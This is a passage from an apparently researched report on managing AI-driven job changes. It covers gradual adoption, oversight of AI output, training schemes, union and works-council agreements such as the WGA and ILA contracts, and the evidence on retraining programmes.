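Tasks with clear rules are the safest to start with. In March 2026 about 50 teachers in New York learned to build AI agents, and they said the agents worked best where the rules and tone were clear and they could point the agent to trusted sources (Sparks 2026, *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses*). Some had built an agent that writes letters to parents in the teacher's own style. But Sparks notes that teachers who hand over these letters may remember less about their students. Before a tool takes over a task, the employer should ask the people who do that task what they learn from it.

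Some employers let staff choose which tasks to give to AI first. Stan (2026) reports in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* that teams at the software company Superhuman choose their own tools, and quotes its head of people: "We don't start with a top-down AI mandate". Staff will probably hand over the work they dislike and keep the work that justifies their jobs, so this approach is likely to protect jobs better than it cuts costs.

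### How fast to go

An employer that introduces the tool slowly can cut posts as people leave, but in the meantime it has to pay more staff than it needs. Suppose the support centre has 100 agents, expects to need 77, and loses 30 every year. The table shows how long it would take to reach 77, depending on how many beginners it keeps hiring.

| Beginners hired per year | Months to reach 77 agents | Years of unneeded agents' time paid for |
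|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 14 | 13 |
| 20 | 28 | 26 |

The plan in the first row avoids dismissals, but the whole loss falls on people who would have been hired. Hiring ten beginners a year takes about four more years of an agent's time in total, which the chatbot would save in a little over two months once the centre had reached 77 agents. That is a modest amount of time to give up to keep the entry route open.

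Going slowly also protects the employer if its forecast is wrong. If the centre turns out to need 81 agents rather than 70, a manager who is reducing numbers through departures can stop at 81, but one who has already dismissed 30 people has to recruit.

The main argument for cutting jobs quickly is that a competitor who does so can lower its prices sooner. Employers also can't count on workers leaving voluntarily. If every support centre in town buys a chatbot, fewer agents will leave because they will have nowhere to go, so relying on departures works worst where the most jobs are being lost.

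### Who checks the output, and who gets trained

Employers tend to underestimate how much checking an AI tool's output needs. The staffing company Robert Half surveyed US hiring managers whose organisations had cut posts because of AI. Among those who later reinstated the same or similar roles, 38% said the work needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected (Hong, 2026, *‘AI rebounding’*). The employer should therefore decide who will check the tool's output, and budget for those hours, before deciding how many people to keep.

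Checking an AI system's work can be a good job or a bad one. In *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (Bussewitz, 2026), Brooks Holtom, a management professor at Georgetown University, suggests that an experienced retail worker could audit a chatbot's conversations and recommend improvements. That work uses what the person knows and might justify a raise. Translators who moved to post-editing got the opposite. The difference depends largely on whether the employer allows enough time for checking and pays for the expertise it needs.

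Everyone whose tasks change needs training, including contractors' staff and the people who will check the output. In *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace*, Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw (2026) found from a representative US survey in November 2025 that use of AI tools at work is uneven. If training is voluntary and held in the evening, the people who already use the tools are the most likely to come.

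Paid training time costs little compared with the savings. Two full days for each of the 100 agents come to 1,600 hours. A chatbot that saves 30% of the centre's hours saves 240 hours a day, so it makes up the 1,600 hours in about seven working days. The first session should come before launch and the second a few weeks later, when people have seen real cases go wrong. Each major change to the underlying model is a reason for another session.

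### What happens to the saved hours

The time a tool saves does not automatically lead to job cuts or better service. Gradient Flow's *New Data Reveals Why Most Gen-AI Pilots Fail* reports that heavy users in a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant spent 31% less time on email, saving 3.6 hours a week. Their time in meetings did not change. Users could speed up work they did alone, but could not individually change how their team met. Use ranged from 6% of weeks in the firms that used the tool least to 75% in those that used it most.

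The time Danish workers saved did not bring them higher pay or shorter hours, as the section on causes described. If the employer doesn't plan how to use the saved time, other tasks may absorb it, and a finance director who notices the saving later may see it as a sign of excess staff.

An employer that wants to keep its workers has to decide in advance how they will use the hours the tool saves. Suppose the support centre saves 30% of its agents' hours and spends a third of that time on calling back customers with unresolved faults and correcting the articles that the chatbot uses. It then needs 80 agents instead of 70. This makes commercial sense only if the extra work is worth the wages, for example because fewer customers leave. If it isn't, the employer will probably cut the extra posts at the next budget review.

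### How beginners still learn the work

Beginners at a support centre often learn on the easy enquiries that a chatbot takes first. If new agents spend three months mainly on routine enquiries, a centre with 77 agents and the same rate of departures, which hires about 23 people a year, has about six beginners at any time. The chatbot leaves roughly 11 jobs' worth of routine work, which is enough for the beginners if experienced agents give it up. If a later version resolves 90% of routine enquiries, only about 4.5 jobs' worth remains, and the five or so beginners would have to learn in some other way. An employer can repeat this calculation for each new version of the tool.

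When the tool assists workers, beginners may produce good work without learning how to do it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,174 adults solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant and then did another exercise without it. People who used the assistant intensively did well on the first task even if they made little effort, but they did substantially better on the second only if they had also worked hard on the first.

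The call-centre assistant left a more lasting benefit. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that when the assistant broke down, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Those agents had months of practice and read each suggestion during a live conversation, whereas the experiment was a single online session. Beginners can evidently learn from an assistant, but the employer should check that they do. One simple way is to have them answer some cases each week before they see the tool's suggestion, and to track whether those answers improve.

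### Moving people within the firm

If a job still shrinks, the employer may have other work to offer. Microsoft trains its entry-level lawyers in different parts of the organisation and teaches them AI skills, so it can move them as the technology changes. Brad Smith, the company's president, says, "You can think of doing that with almost any job we have", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big companies aim to ease AI transition for American workers*.

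The idea is sensible because it starts before anyone's job has gone and spares people having to find a new employer. But Microsoft gave it as an example without saying how many lawyers have taken part, how many have moved, or what they earn afterwards. It is also unclear whether the company hires as many new lawyers as before. Lawyers at a rich software company are among the people best placed to move, and Microsoft helps to fund the organisation it was promoting when it described the scheme. Bussewitz reports that the company was also among those announcing AI-related job cuts in 2026, so cross-training some staff evidently doesn't rule out dismissing others.

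Redeployment also depends on vacancies. Salesforce, for example, moved only hundreds of people when it cut 4,000 support roles. A company whose only business is a 100-agent support centre has even fewer jobs to move people into. It could, however, arrange for other local employers to interview its staff before their jobs end.

### What developers offer

Developers mostly help workers by training them to use AI, and they usually report how many people the training has reached.

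The best-known scheme for a single occupation is the National Academy for AI Instruction in New York. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with 1.8 million members, set it up in July 2025 with its New York affiliate, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy has $23 million in funding, including $10 million from OpenAI over five years, of which $2 million is in kind, such as computing access and engineering support. It aims to train 400,000 teachers, which works out at about $58 each. That is enough for a workshop or an online course, but hardly enough for regular coaching.

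Teachers run the courses. An instructor said that the AI companies have no part in writing them, though company staff sometimes visit to answer questions and collect feedback (Buyinza, 2026, *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation's Classrooms?*). AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, said in May 2026 that the firms had kept their promise not to influence the curriculum. The firms were slower to accept the union's standards on safety and privacy because they would have to change their products, according to *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026). Microsoft and Anthropic have since signed binding agreements, according to AFT (2026) and a later AFT announcement.

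Buyinza gives the academy's target but not the number of teachers trained so far. Even a large number would be hard to interpret, because other training is growing too. Education Week (2025) found in a survey of 693 educators that half of American teachers had attended at least one session on AI by autumn 2025, up from 13% two years earlier. The academy was only a few months old then, so school districts must have provided most of that training. AI also threatens few teaching jobs at present. The academy is therefore a good model of how an occupation can control its own training, but it provides little evidence about whether training saves jobs.

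OpenAI's own programme is much larger. Since September 2024 its Academy has held more than 250 events, and more than 4 million people have engaged with its content, according to *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years, Launches Community Trainer Program* (2026). "Engaged" could mean anything from finishing a course to opening a page. The company is now training staff from schools, workforce organisations and community groups to lead sessions. It also plans to certify 10 million Americans by 2030, starting with a course inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's Chaya Nayak told Congress that this course certifies "job-ready AI skills", while the full certification requires further coursework and a practical project. Employers therefore have reason to ask applicants which of the two they hold.

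Microsoft (2025) promised that its Elevate Academy would help 20 million people earn an AI credential by mid-2027. Google has put $50 million into an initiative for skilled trades, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push*. That initiative prepares people for a different kind of work and does little for someone whose present job is changing.

None of these counts is evidence that anyone kept a job or earned more. To show that the training helped, a developer would have to compare people who took it with similar people who didn't, and follow both groups for at least a year.

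### The AlphaFold course

AlphaFold, a field-specific system made by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. According to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), its predictions have reached millions of people who had seldom worked with protein structures before. Newcomers could easily trust a bad prediction, so EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) and Google DeepMind wrote a course together.

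The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AlphaFold A practical guide Online Tutorial* (2024) describes the course as free, about three hours long and suitable for anyone from undergraduate level upwards. The course covers AlphaFold's strengths and weaknesses, how to get predictions, and how other scientists have used them, according to the institute's interview about it. In January 2025 the partners also held a summit that taught people to train others, which its coordinator describes on the web page *Training*.

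The course has two features worth copying: an institute that the field already trusts helped to write it, and learners study the limits of one tool in one kind of work instead of general advice on prompts. There is as little evidence of results here as elsewhere. On the feedback form for materials from EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Education Summit*, people give a rating and say whether they will apply what they learned. The answers can improve a course, but they can't show whether a laboratory technician whose skills AlphaFold has made less scarce is better off.

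### Whether training changes results

Researchers have begun to test training separately from the tool. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), at Microsoft, ran a field experiment with 388 employees of a large American retailer, all of whom had the same AI tool. Some had training that encouraged them to treat the AI as a partner in thinking, which was associated with better documents at the top of the quality range. Others had to follow a fixed procedure for using the AI together in pairs, and they produced far fewer documents, of lower quality, than people left to work as they liked.

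How well people use the tool may matter more than their education. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people similar to early-career office workers to study a technical subject with or without a language model. Gains depended on how well people could draw out, filter and verify the model's answers, not on their earlier grades or prior knowledge. Giving people concept maps, which show how the ideas in a subject connect, narrowed the differences in results. Anand and Idan recommend short training in using AI, which is a reasonable inference, though concept maps are a different kind of help from such training.

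A larger trial should give a clearer answer. More than 700 relationship managers in Mexico and Spain, all working for one global bank, have access to generative AI. Those in a random selection of roughly 300 branches get a short, intensive course built around their daily work. The trial is due to end in June 2027, according to its registry entry, *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training*. Because all the managers have the tool, any difference between the branches should come from the training. Assigning whole branches also makes trained managers less likely to pass on what they learned to the comparison group.

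The bank trial covers performance, and the two finished experiments covered documents and learning, so none of them measures jobs or pay. The employers in these trials could also record who is still employed a year or two later, and what they are paid.

### Cutting staff before the tool can do the work

The Swedish payments company Klarna relied heavily on a chatbot for customer service, then began recruiting people again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that it had gone too far. But the new hiring did not restore the old jobs. Klarna told Hong that it was hiring only a "small number" of highly skilled people and needed human agents for "complex, sensitive cases".

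Ford hired or promoted 350 experienced engineers in June 2026 after AI tools for quality control fell short. The company still credits AI with some of its quality improvement and says AI works best alongside deep technical expertise. Some of the 350 already worked at Ford, so the figure is not a count of dismissed workers who were rehired.

Surveys suggest that such reversals are common, although the figures vary widely:

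- Robert Half found that 32% of the hiring managers whose organisations had cut posts for AI later reinstated the same or similar roles.
- Forrester, a research firm, says 55% of employers regret their AI layoffs, and it expects companies to reverse half of all such layoffs quietly, Stan reports.
- SHL, which sells tests for assessing job applicants and staff, found that 19.1% of American workers said AI had replaced them and their employer had then asked them back.

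The SHL figure can't be right as a share of all workers. Applied to the roughly 151 million American jobs, it would mean about 29 million people had been replaced, but employers blamed AI for only about 176,000 announced cuts in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026. Those announcements miss many losses, but not enough to explain the gap. SHL surveyed 1,029 employed Americans online, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026). Some may have counted a change of duties as being replaced.

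Robert Half's figure is more useful because it is based on employers that had made cuts. Among managers who reinstated roles, the most common reason, cited by 40%, was that the work needed knowledge of the organisation that AI couldn't replace. But 39% cited growing demand, which could happen even if the tool worked perfectly. Robert Half also has a commercial interest in rehiring, because it earns its money by finding staff for employers.

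A reversal doesn't necessarily help the people who lost their jobs. Forrester expects the jobs to come back offshore or at significantly lower pay. In SHL's survey, 51% of those asked back wanted a substantial pay rise, 42% wanted written guarantees about job security, and 40% wanted to know how their employer would use AI in the role. Holtom advises returning workers to ask for a one-year renewable contract that pays compensation if the company ends it early.

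The first warning sign, often visible before the cuts, is that managers can't describe the work they plan to automate. Company procedures are often poorly documented, and Betsy Summers of Forrester told Bussewitz that employers overlook work outside the formal job description, such as keeping a team together. Other warning signs are scheduling the cuts for a date before the trial's results and planning to cut jobs to pay for AI development, since neither decision depends on whether the tool can do the job.

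After the launch, the daily figures show whether the employer has cut too many jobs. If the support centre has cut to 70 agents and the work needs 81, each agent has about 16% too much work, which should show within weeks as longer waits and more overtime. The chatbot will pass more enquiries back to people than the developer promised, and customers will call again about enquiries it recorded as resolved. An employer that postpones the next round of cuts until these figures settle can correct the mistake cheaply. One that has already let everyone go should at least offer the posts to its former staff first, at their old pay.

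### Training that is mainly marketing

Developers have a commercial reason to teach people their products. OpenAI's community for "champions", whom it describes as people who influence AI adoption within customer organisations, had 8,641 members. Microsoft announced its training scheme for educators alongside free subscriptions for university students. According to UFT's *AI academy launches*, people at the teachers' academy's first workshops practised on Microsoft's Copilot and other products, and a Microsoft product manager was among the speakers, although the unions endorse no tool. The AlphaFold course requires a Google account.

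Practising on the product you will use at work is the quickest way to learn it, so a course is not flawed just because it teaches a named product. The Microsoft manager said that good prompting carries over to any platform, and a buyer can check that claim by asking whether the course would still be useful after a change of supplier. Bad signs include a course that never covers when not to use the tool, a certificate awarded for attendance, and a progress report that counts only sign-ups and badges.

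A large training budget can also distract from what is happening to the jobs. Axios reports that Amazon has spent more than $1 billion retraining its staff while speeding up the automation of its warehouses. Before accepting a developer's offer of training, an employer or a union can ask how many of the people trained at earlier customers still had their jobs a year later, what they earned, and how many beginners those customers hired that year.

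## Agreeing terms through unions, professional bodies and works councils

An employer that promises to introduce a tool slowly can later change its mind. A collective agreement, a contract between a union and one or more employers, makes such promises binding for several years. It can set how much notice workers get before a tool arrives, what the tool may do, who signs off its output and what people earn for correcting it. It can also cover severance, the use of workers' output as training data, and who gets first claim on new jobs. Several American unions have agreed terms like these since 2018, and German law gives elected works councils some of the same powers. Most evidence on results comes from the unions and employers themselves.

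### Pay for correcting AI's work

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. At the start of the strike, the studios offered only annual meetings to discuss technology, according to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*. The strike ended on 27 September 2023 with a contract that ran until May 2026.

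Under Article 72 of the memorandum of agreement from WGA (2023), AI is not a writer, so the text it produces is not "literary material", the contract's term for the work that earns writers pay and credit. A studio that gives a writer AI-generated text to work from must disclose its origin and can't use it as a reason to lower the writer's fee or credit.

If a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires a writer to rewrite it, it must pay that writer at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra payment due when a writer starts with no assigned material. If it then hires another writer to revise that version, it can pay the lower rewrite minimum. Translators who do post-editing have no such rule, so agencies can pay them much less for correcting a machine's draft.

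Writers may use AI if the studio consents. The studio can't require them to use a program that writes script text, though it can require other AI tools, such as a plagiarism checker. It also has to meet the Guild at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how it uses AI.

The Guild has met every major studio under this clause. According to its magazine, Written By, it had seen no evidence that they were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work on such material. The pay rule may have removed the incentive to do so. But studios also want scripts whose copyright they can defend, and Article 72 lets them refuse AI use that might endanger it, so they may have held back for that reason instead.

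The rules don't protect the number of writing jobs. Article 72 alone does not forbid a studio from filming a script that no person wrote. The industry has also shrunk for other reasons, and the WGA, summarizing its 2026 deal, attributes part of the strain on the writers' health fund to job losses.

Members approved that deal in April 2026 by 4,282 votes to 456, and it runs until May 2030. It keeps the 2023 rules and adds one on training data, set out in the memorandum from WGA (2026). A studio must notify the Guild if it sells an outside company a licence to train a commercial, public-facing AI system on members' scripts. The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, including payment to writers, "if any". Writers therefore have no veto and no guaranteed payment. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* guide could easily lead members to expect more, because it describes the notice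 as covering any payment for writers.

The clause doesn't apply if a studio trains its own system, licenses scripts to an affiliate or charges nothing for the licence. The Guild is in a weak position here because the studios own the copyright in the scripts. It has urged them to take action against AI companies that trained on scripts without permission, and has backed other copyright owners in court.

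### Who operates the machines at the ports

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, signed its current contract with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), an employers' group, in March 2025. The contract covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports and raises pay by 62% over six years, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. It runs until 30 September 2030.

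The contract text, published by USMX, bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning any that are "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Operators may remotely run the cranes that stack containers in the yard, but the employer must have at least one operator per crane whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Employers may not use automation or AI for clerical work. A clerk must watch every container pass through the gate in real time and check it against the booking.

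Employers can introduce other technology after following a set procedure, which they have to complete before buying it:

1. The employer writes to a joint committee and the local union, describing the technology, the number of workers it needs, any new work it creates and the training.
2. The employer and the local union have 120 days to agree terms. During that time the employer can demonstrate the technology for up to 30 days.
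3. If they fail to agree, the joint committee, which has equal numbers from each side, has 30 days to settle the open issues.
4. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within 30 days. The arbitrator has to rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing.

A contested case can take 210 days plus the hearing. Afterwards, the union can request that an outside auditor, chosen by both sides, check that the technology works as the employer described. An employer that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a local fund for workers. If the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

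A dispute in Norfolk, Virginia, tested how far such a contract reaches. In August 2025 the ILA sued the Port of Virginia and its chief executive, accusing them of forcing new rail-mounted cranes on dockworkers (Virginia Mercury, *Labor union sues Port of Virginia CEO over alleged contract violations*, 2025). The terminal operator had signed the contract, but the port authority argued that it was not the employer and did not have to recognise the agreement, according to World Port Development (2026). A federal judge acknowledged that the operator had installed the automated cranes without consulting the union, but dismissed the case. According to FreightWaves' *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*, the reasons were mainly technical and the union can file again. A union negotiating over a tool should find out who will buy it and try to get that organisation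 to sign too.

### Notice and severance in hotels

Hotel and casino unions have concentrated on getting notice of new technology. The Culinary Union represents about 60,000 hospitality workers in Las Vegas and Reno. Its 2018 contracts required employers to give notice of new technology, negotiate over it and train workers free of charge, including for any jobs the technology created, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Pandemic accelerates adoption of self-service tech in resorts*. Bloomberg Law's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023) reported that the union agreed stronger terms with the casino company Caesars in November 2023.

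A 2026 contract for New York's hotel workers ended employers' right to introduce technology without the union's agreement, according to the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council's *Enhanced job security*. The Meeting Magazines describes an earlier clause at Marriott hotels, modelled on a 1960 agreement that protected West Coast dockworkers when their ports mechanised.

| Agreement | Notice of new technology | What else the employer must do |
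|---|---|---|
| Caesars, Las Vegas, 2023 | Six months | Offer retraining, severance and continued benefits to workers affected or laid off |
| New York hotels, July 2026 to June 2034 | 120 days | Bargain with the union before making any change |
| Marriott hotels | 165 days, or 30 days to change existing technology | Notify a union technology committee |

In Las Vegas, a worker who loses a job to technology gets $2,000 for every year worked, according to the Culinary Union's *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers*. Ted Pappageorge, the union's secretary-treasurer, said in the same piece that the protection also applies when an AI tool has no effect on jobs at first but eliminates some later. This is useful for any tool built on a general-purpose model, because the developer can replace the model long after the notice period has ended.

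Pappageorge also said in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way* that the union had invoked its technology protections "multiple times every month" since 2023. The union would need to publish how many workers kept their jobs as a result, and how many took the severance, before anyone could judge the protections.

The support centre from earlier sections expects to need 23 fewer agents, and 30 of its 100 agents leave every year. If it stops hiring when it gives six months' notice, 15 people will have left by the time the chatbot arrives and it will have to dismiss only eight. With 120 days' notice it would have to dismiss about 13. If the eight have worked there for five years on average, severance on the Las Vegas terms costs $80,000, about what 23 American agents earn in five weeks. But the centre would also leave 15 vacancies unfilled,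 so the notice would shift most of the job losses from current agents to people it would otherwise have hired.

Unions that negotiate after a tool arrives have less to bargain with. Campus dining workers at Iona University in New York State won contract language on technology only after a new dining hall with AI ordering kiosks and a checkout-free shop opened in August 2025. By then they had seen automation displace experienced staff, according to RWDSU's *Human Rights in a Digital Dining Hall*.

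### Works councils in Germany

German law gives workers some of these rights. Under Gesetze im Internet's *Works Constitution Act*, employees of a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council, which represents them and is separate from any union. The council's powers range from a right to information to co-determination, where the employer can't go ahead without the council's agreement or a ruling from a conciliation board.

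Not every AI project triggers all of these powers. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises employers to expect the general right to information to apply in every project, and often co-determination under section 87 of the act as well. The most important part of section 87 for AI covers technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. It would probably cover an assistant that logs every reply a support agent sends. A chatbot that answers customers by itself threatens more jobs, but it might not be covered.

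In January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court ruled that a medical technology company's group works council had no right of co-determination over staff use of ChatGPT. The company had let staff use the tool in a web browser through private accounts and had issued guidelines without involving the council, according to Rödl's *AI systems in the employment relationship*. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) explains that the council had no such right because any monitoring did not come from the tool itself and nobody had shown that using AI at work harmed employees' health. The ruling could have been different if staff had used company accounts that stored their conversations.

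When an employer introduces AI, German law treats an outside expert as necessary, so the works council doesn't have to prove that it needs one, according to Luther's *The implications of mobile working and artificial intelligence for works constitution law*. In companies with more than 20 employees, the council usually also has the right to negotiate a social plan, a package of severance and other help, when a major change eliminates jobs. German councils therefore have a strong say over surveillance and compensation, but a weaker one over whether the employer automates the work.

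A determined works council can still shape a company's AI rules. Haipeter et al. (2024) studied the rules at Deutsche Telekom and found that the group works council's participation had important effects. Deutsche Telekom is a large company with a long tradition of co-determination, so a small firm's council may not have as much influence.

Employers complain about the time negotiations take, but some of the delay is avoidable. The CHRO Association's *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), a guide for HR chiefs, recommends one master agreement with a short addendum for each system, rather than negotiating each tool from scratch. It recommends a joint committee that meets even when no project is under way. Other European countries also have works councils, and Stan reports that a revised EU directive will set financial penalties for failing to consult them.

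### Standards set by professional bodies

Professional bodies define competent practice, and their definitions have influence when regulators, insurers, courts or customers adopt them. They rarely bargain over pay and don't call strikes.

Payment rules and malpractice insurance already keep a physician involved in radiology, as the section on demand described. In 2024 the American College of Radiology added a voluntary scheme, ARCH-AI, that recognises hospitals and clinics for managing AI well. To qualify, they need a group responsible for AI, an inventory of their AI tools and a way to monitor how the tools perform. These tasks give radiologists a role in supervising AI, but the scheme doesn't set how many radiologists a hospital should employ.

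In 2020 the College also joined the Radiological Society of North America in urging the FDA to be cautious about software that works without a radiologist. Some tools were unreliable when used at new hospitals, which was a good reason for caution. But the position also protects members' work, so a regulator should judge it by patient outcomes.

A rule that a human must sign off also protects fewer jobs than it seems to. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram, but the number of readings fell by 44%. A professional body that wants to protect time for careful checking has to set workload standards as well as require sign-off.

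Translators' associations have less power because in most places anyone can sell translations. Their main achievement on post-editing is a 2017 international standard, ISO 18587. It covers full post-editing, in which a person brings the machine's text up to the quality of a human translation, and sets out the qualifications that person needs. The standard is voluntary for agencies and doesn't cover the lighter checking that many customers now buy.

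The standard also sets no rates, and associations that set them for their members can break the law. In 1997 the US Federal Trade Commission ruled against the International Association of Conference Interpreters for fixing its members' fees. An association can still publish surveys of what members earn, explain how to price post-editing by the hour instead of by the word, and warn members about bad contracts.

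### Sharing the gains and slowing the tools

The container royalty at US East Coast ports is a clear example of workers sharing the gains from a labour-saving technology. Dockworkers once handled cargo piece by piece, and containers eliminated much of that work. Since 1960 employers have paid royalties into funds for dockworkers. Three of these royalties are now $1 each per ton of container cargo that members of the International Longshoremen's Association did not pack or unpack. Two top up wages and one pays for health care. Because the payments depend on the amount of cargo, they continue as the number of workers falls. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that the 2025 contract increased payouts to workers. A support centre could pay into a similar fund for each enquiry its chatbot resolves.

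Bargaining can also bring workers' knowledge of the job into the choice of a tool. The port contract gives the union a chance to do this through demonstrations and staffing plans. There is little evidence on whether tools introduced this way work better.

The loss from delay is easier to estimate. If the support centre had to follow the port procedure to the end, the chatbot would arrive 210 days late. It saves 30 agents' worth of work, so the employer would forgo savings of about 17 years of one agent's time (30 × 210 / 365). This is a real loss to the employer, and perhaps to customers, if the tool works, but if it fails, the delay is cheaper than dismissing people and then having to replace them, as Klarna had to.

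Outright bans are harder to defend on these grounds. The ban on AI in port clerical work lasts until 2030 however good the software becomes. Terminal operators say the lack of automation at the Port of New York and New Jersey holds back growth and efficiency, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*. But they would gain from automation, and their claim is not a measurement. The contract also allows more technology than the bans suggest. Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) cites a source close to the talks who said ports got more leeway to modernise in return for hiring new workers when they do.

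Whether these protections disadvantage entrants depends on the clause. Severance based on years of service goes to incumbents, and long notice periods make it easier for employers to shrink their workforce by not hiring. A minimum number of crane operators keeps jobs open to entrants because the port has to replace operators who retire. The writers' minimum fees also apply to someone selling a first script. A union that wants to protect beginners should therefore negotiate staffing levels or a set number of trainee places, even if its current members would prefer more severance.

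Work can also move to firms outside the agreement. The packing and unpacking of containers, for example, largely left the docks, and both sides accept in the port contract that winning it back would require pay in line with local competitors and no restrictive rules. They also want to regain customs inspection work that recently went to outside contractors.

To stop further losses, the contract requires employers to keep work in the port area and have ILA members do it, even when technology would let them move it elsewhere. Employers also can't give dockworkers' traditional work to a company they partly own unless that company employs workers covered by the contract. Port employers can accept such terms because ships have to dock somewhere. By contrast, an employer can send customer enquiries to another country within weeks, so support agents' terms need to cover outsourcing as well as AI.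 Even then, a competitor with no agreement may take the customers.

### Freelancers and platform workers

Competition law is the main reason freelancers lack these agreements. It generally treats self-employed people as separate businesses, so an authority can consider it price-fixing if they agree on minimum rates. Freelancers also seldom know who else works for the same client, and the client can quietly replace anyone who refuses its terms.

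Screenwriters also move from job to job, but the studios hire them as employees, so their union can bargain. The Guild's minimum pay applies at every company that has signed its agreement, and so many have signed that a studio can't easily find experienced writers outside it. Translators would need both a legal right to bargain and enough agencies taking part in the negotiations to get a similar rule on post-editing.

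In 2022 the European Commission issued guidelines that allow self-employed people without staff to bargain collectively in some cases, for example when they earn at least half their income from one client or work through a digital platform. The guidelines remove a legal risk, but they don't oblige a client to negotiate. Writers' and translators' groups have also offered individual members wording for their contracts. In 2023, for example, the Authors Guild published model clauses that require an author's consent before a publisher uses AI to translate a book. A newcomer who asks for such a clause risks losing the commission, though a well-known author may get it accepted.

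Many experienced translators refuse post-editing, but individual refusals give agencies no reason to raise rates or change other terms while other translators accept the work.

Platform workers also struggle to find a workplace in which to organise. Since 2024, German regional courts in Cologne, Schleswig-Holstein and Hamburg have ruled that a delivery area can't elect a works council if an app gives the instructions and no manager is based there, according to Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations*. A company can thus avoid a works council by the way it organises its management, even when its couriers are employees.

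Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise in November 2024, and California passed a similar law in 2025. These laws let drivers bargain with Uber and Lyft, whose share of the fare greatly affects their pay, as the figures from San Francisco showed. Drivers can't use them to bargain with Waymo, which doesn't employ them and decides how many driverless cars to put on the road. To influence that number, drivers have to lobby city and state officials, as the dockworkers in Norfolk may have to do over the port authority's cranes.

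## Retraining people whose jobs go

Notice and severance give displaced workers time and money, but most of them still need another job. Retraining is a popular answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *RAISE US* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft are funding a nonprofit to provide it. Whoever arranges the help, such as a union, an employer or a council, has to decide who needs training, which jobs to prepare them for and which provider to use. Trainees also need money to live on, and the organiser needs a way to check whether the training worked.

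### What an average programme achieves

The most reliable evidence on job training comes from randomised trials. A programme with more applicants than places chooses people by lottery, and researchers later compare the winners with the losers. Because chance decided who got a place, the two groups should be equally motivated and skilled, so a clear difference between them comes from the offer of a place. Researchers count everyone who won a place, including those who never turned up, because otherwise they would be comparing the keenest winners with all the losers.

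In a review published by Anthropic in August 2026, David Roodman, an independent economist, and Maxim Massenkoff, who works for Anthropic, combined the results of 56 randomised American studies of training programmes. Offering someone a place raised their chance of having a job by two to three percentage points and their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. Governments recovered more than half of this cost through extra tax and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly broke even overall.

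Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers at scale. Anthropic has a stake in what people believe about retraining, but this conclusion hardly makes the company look good. According to Workshift, a news site on education and work, Anthropic's Claude extracted the details and results from the studies. Workshift gives slightly lower averages, of about two points and $800 a year.

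The people in these trials were mostly young or on low incomes, and trained for about six months for jobs such as nursing aide, welder or IT support technician. The review also leaves out apprenticeships and community colleges, so it is only a rough guide to how retraining would affect experienced office workers.

Suppose the support centre dismisses all 23 agents whose work the chatbot has taken. Retraining them at an average of $13,000 each would cost $299,000. It would raise their employment rate by 2 to 3 percentage points, equivalent to 0.46 to 0.69 of one extra person in work, and their combined earnings by about $23,000 a year. Most of the 23 would have found work without the course, so a provider could truthfully report that 18 of them had jobs a year later even though the training had made the difference for fewer than one.

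At $1,000 a year, a trainee's extra earnings take 13 years to match the cost of the training place, and the effect on employment may fade. According to The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), a digest of the review written by a language model, programmes that mainly provide training raise employment by 2.8 percentage points in the second year and 1.7 points in years three to five. What Works Growth's *Employment training* (2016), a British review, also concludes that training adults can raise earnings and employment, but only modestly.

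### Who needs training and who needs help finding a job

Some of the 23 agents could start another job next week if they knew about it. They need job-search help, which costs much less than a course. This can include showing people where to look, helping them with travel and other costs, and teaching them to explain their qualifications to employers. Such help often improves employment, according to J-PAL's *Reducing search barriers for job seekers*.

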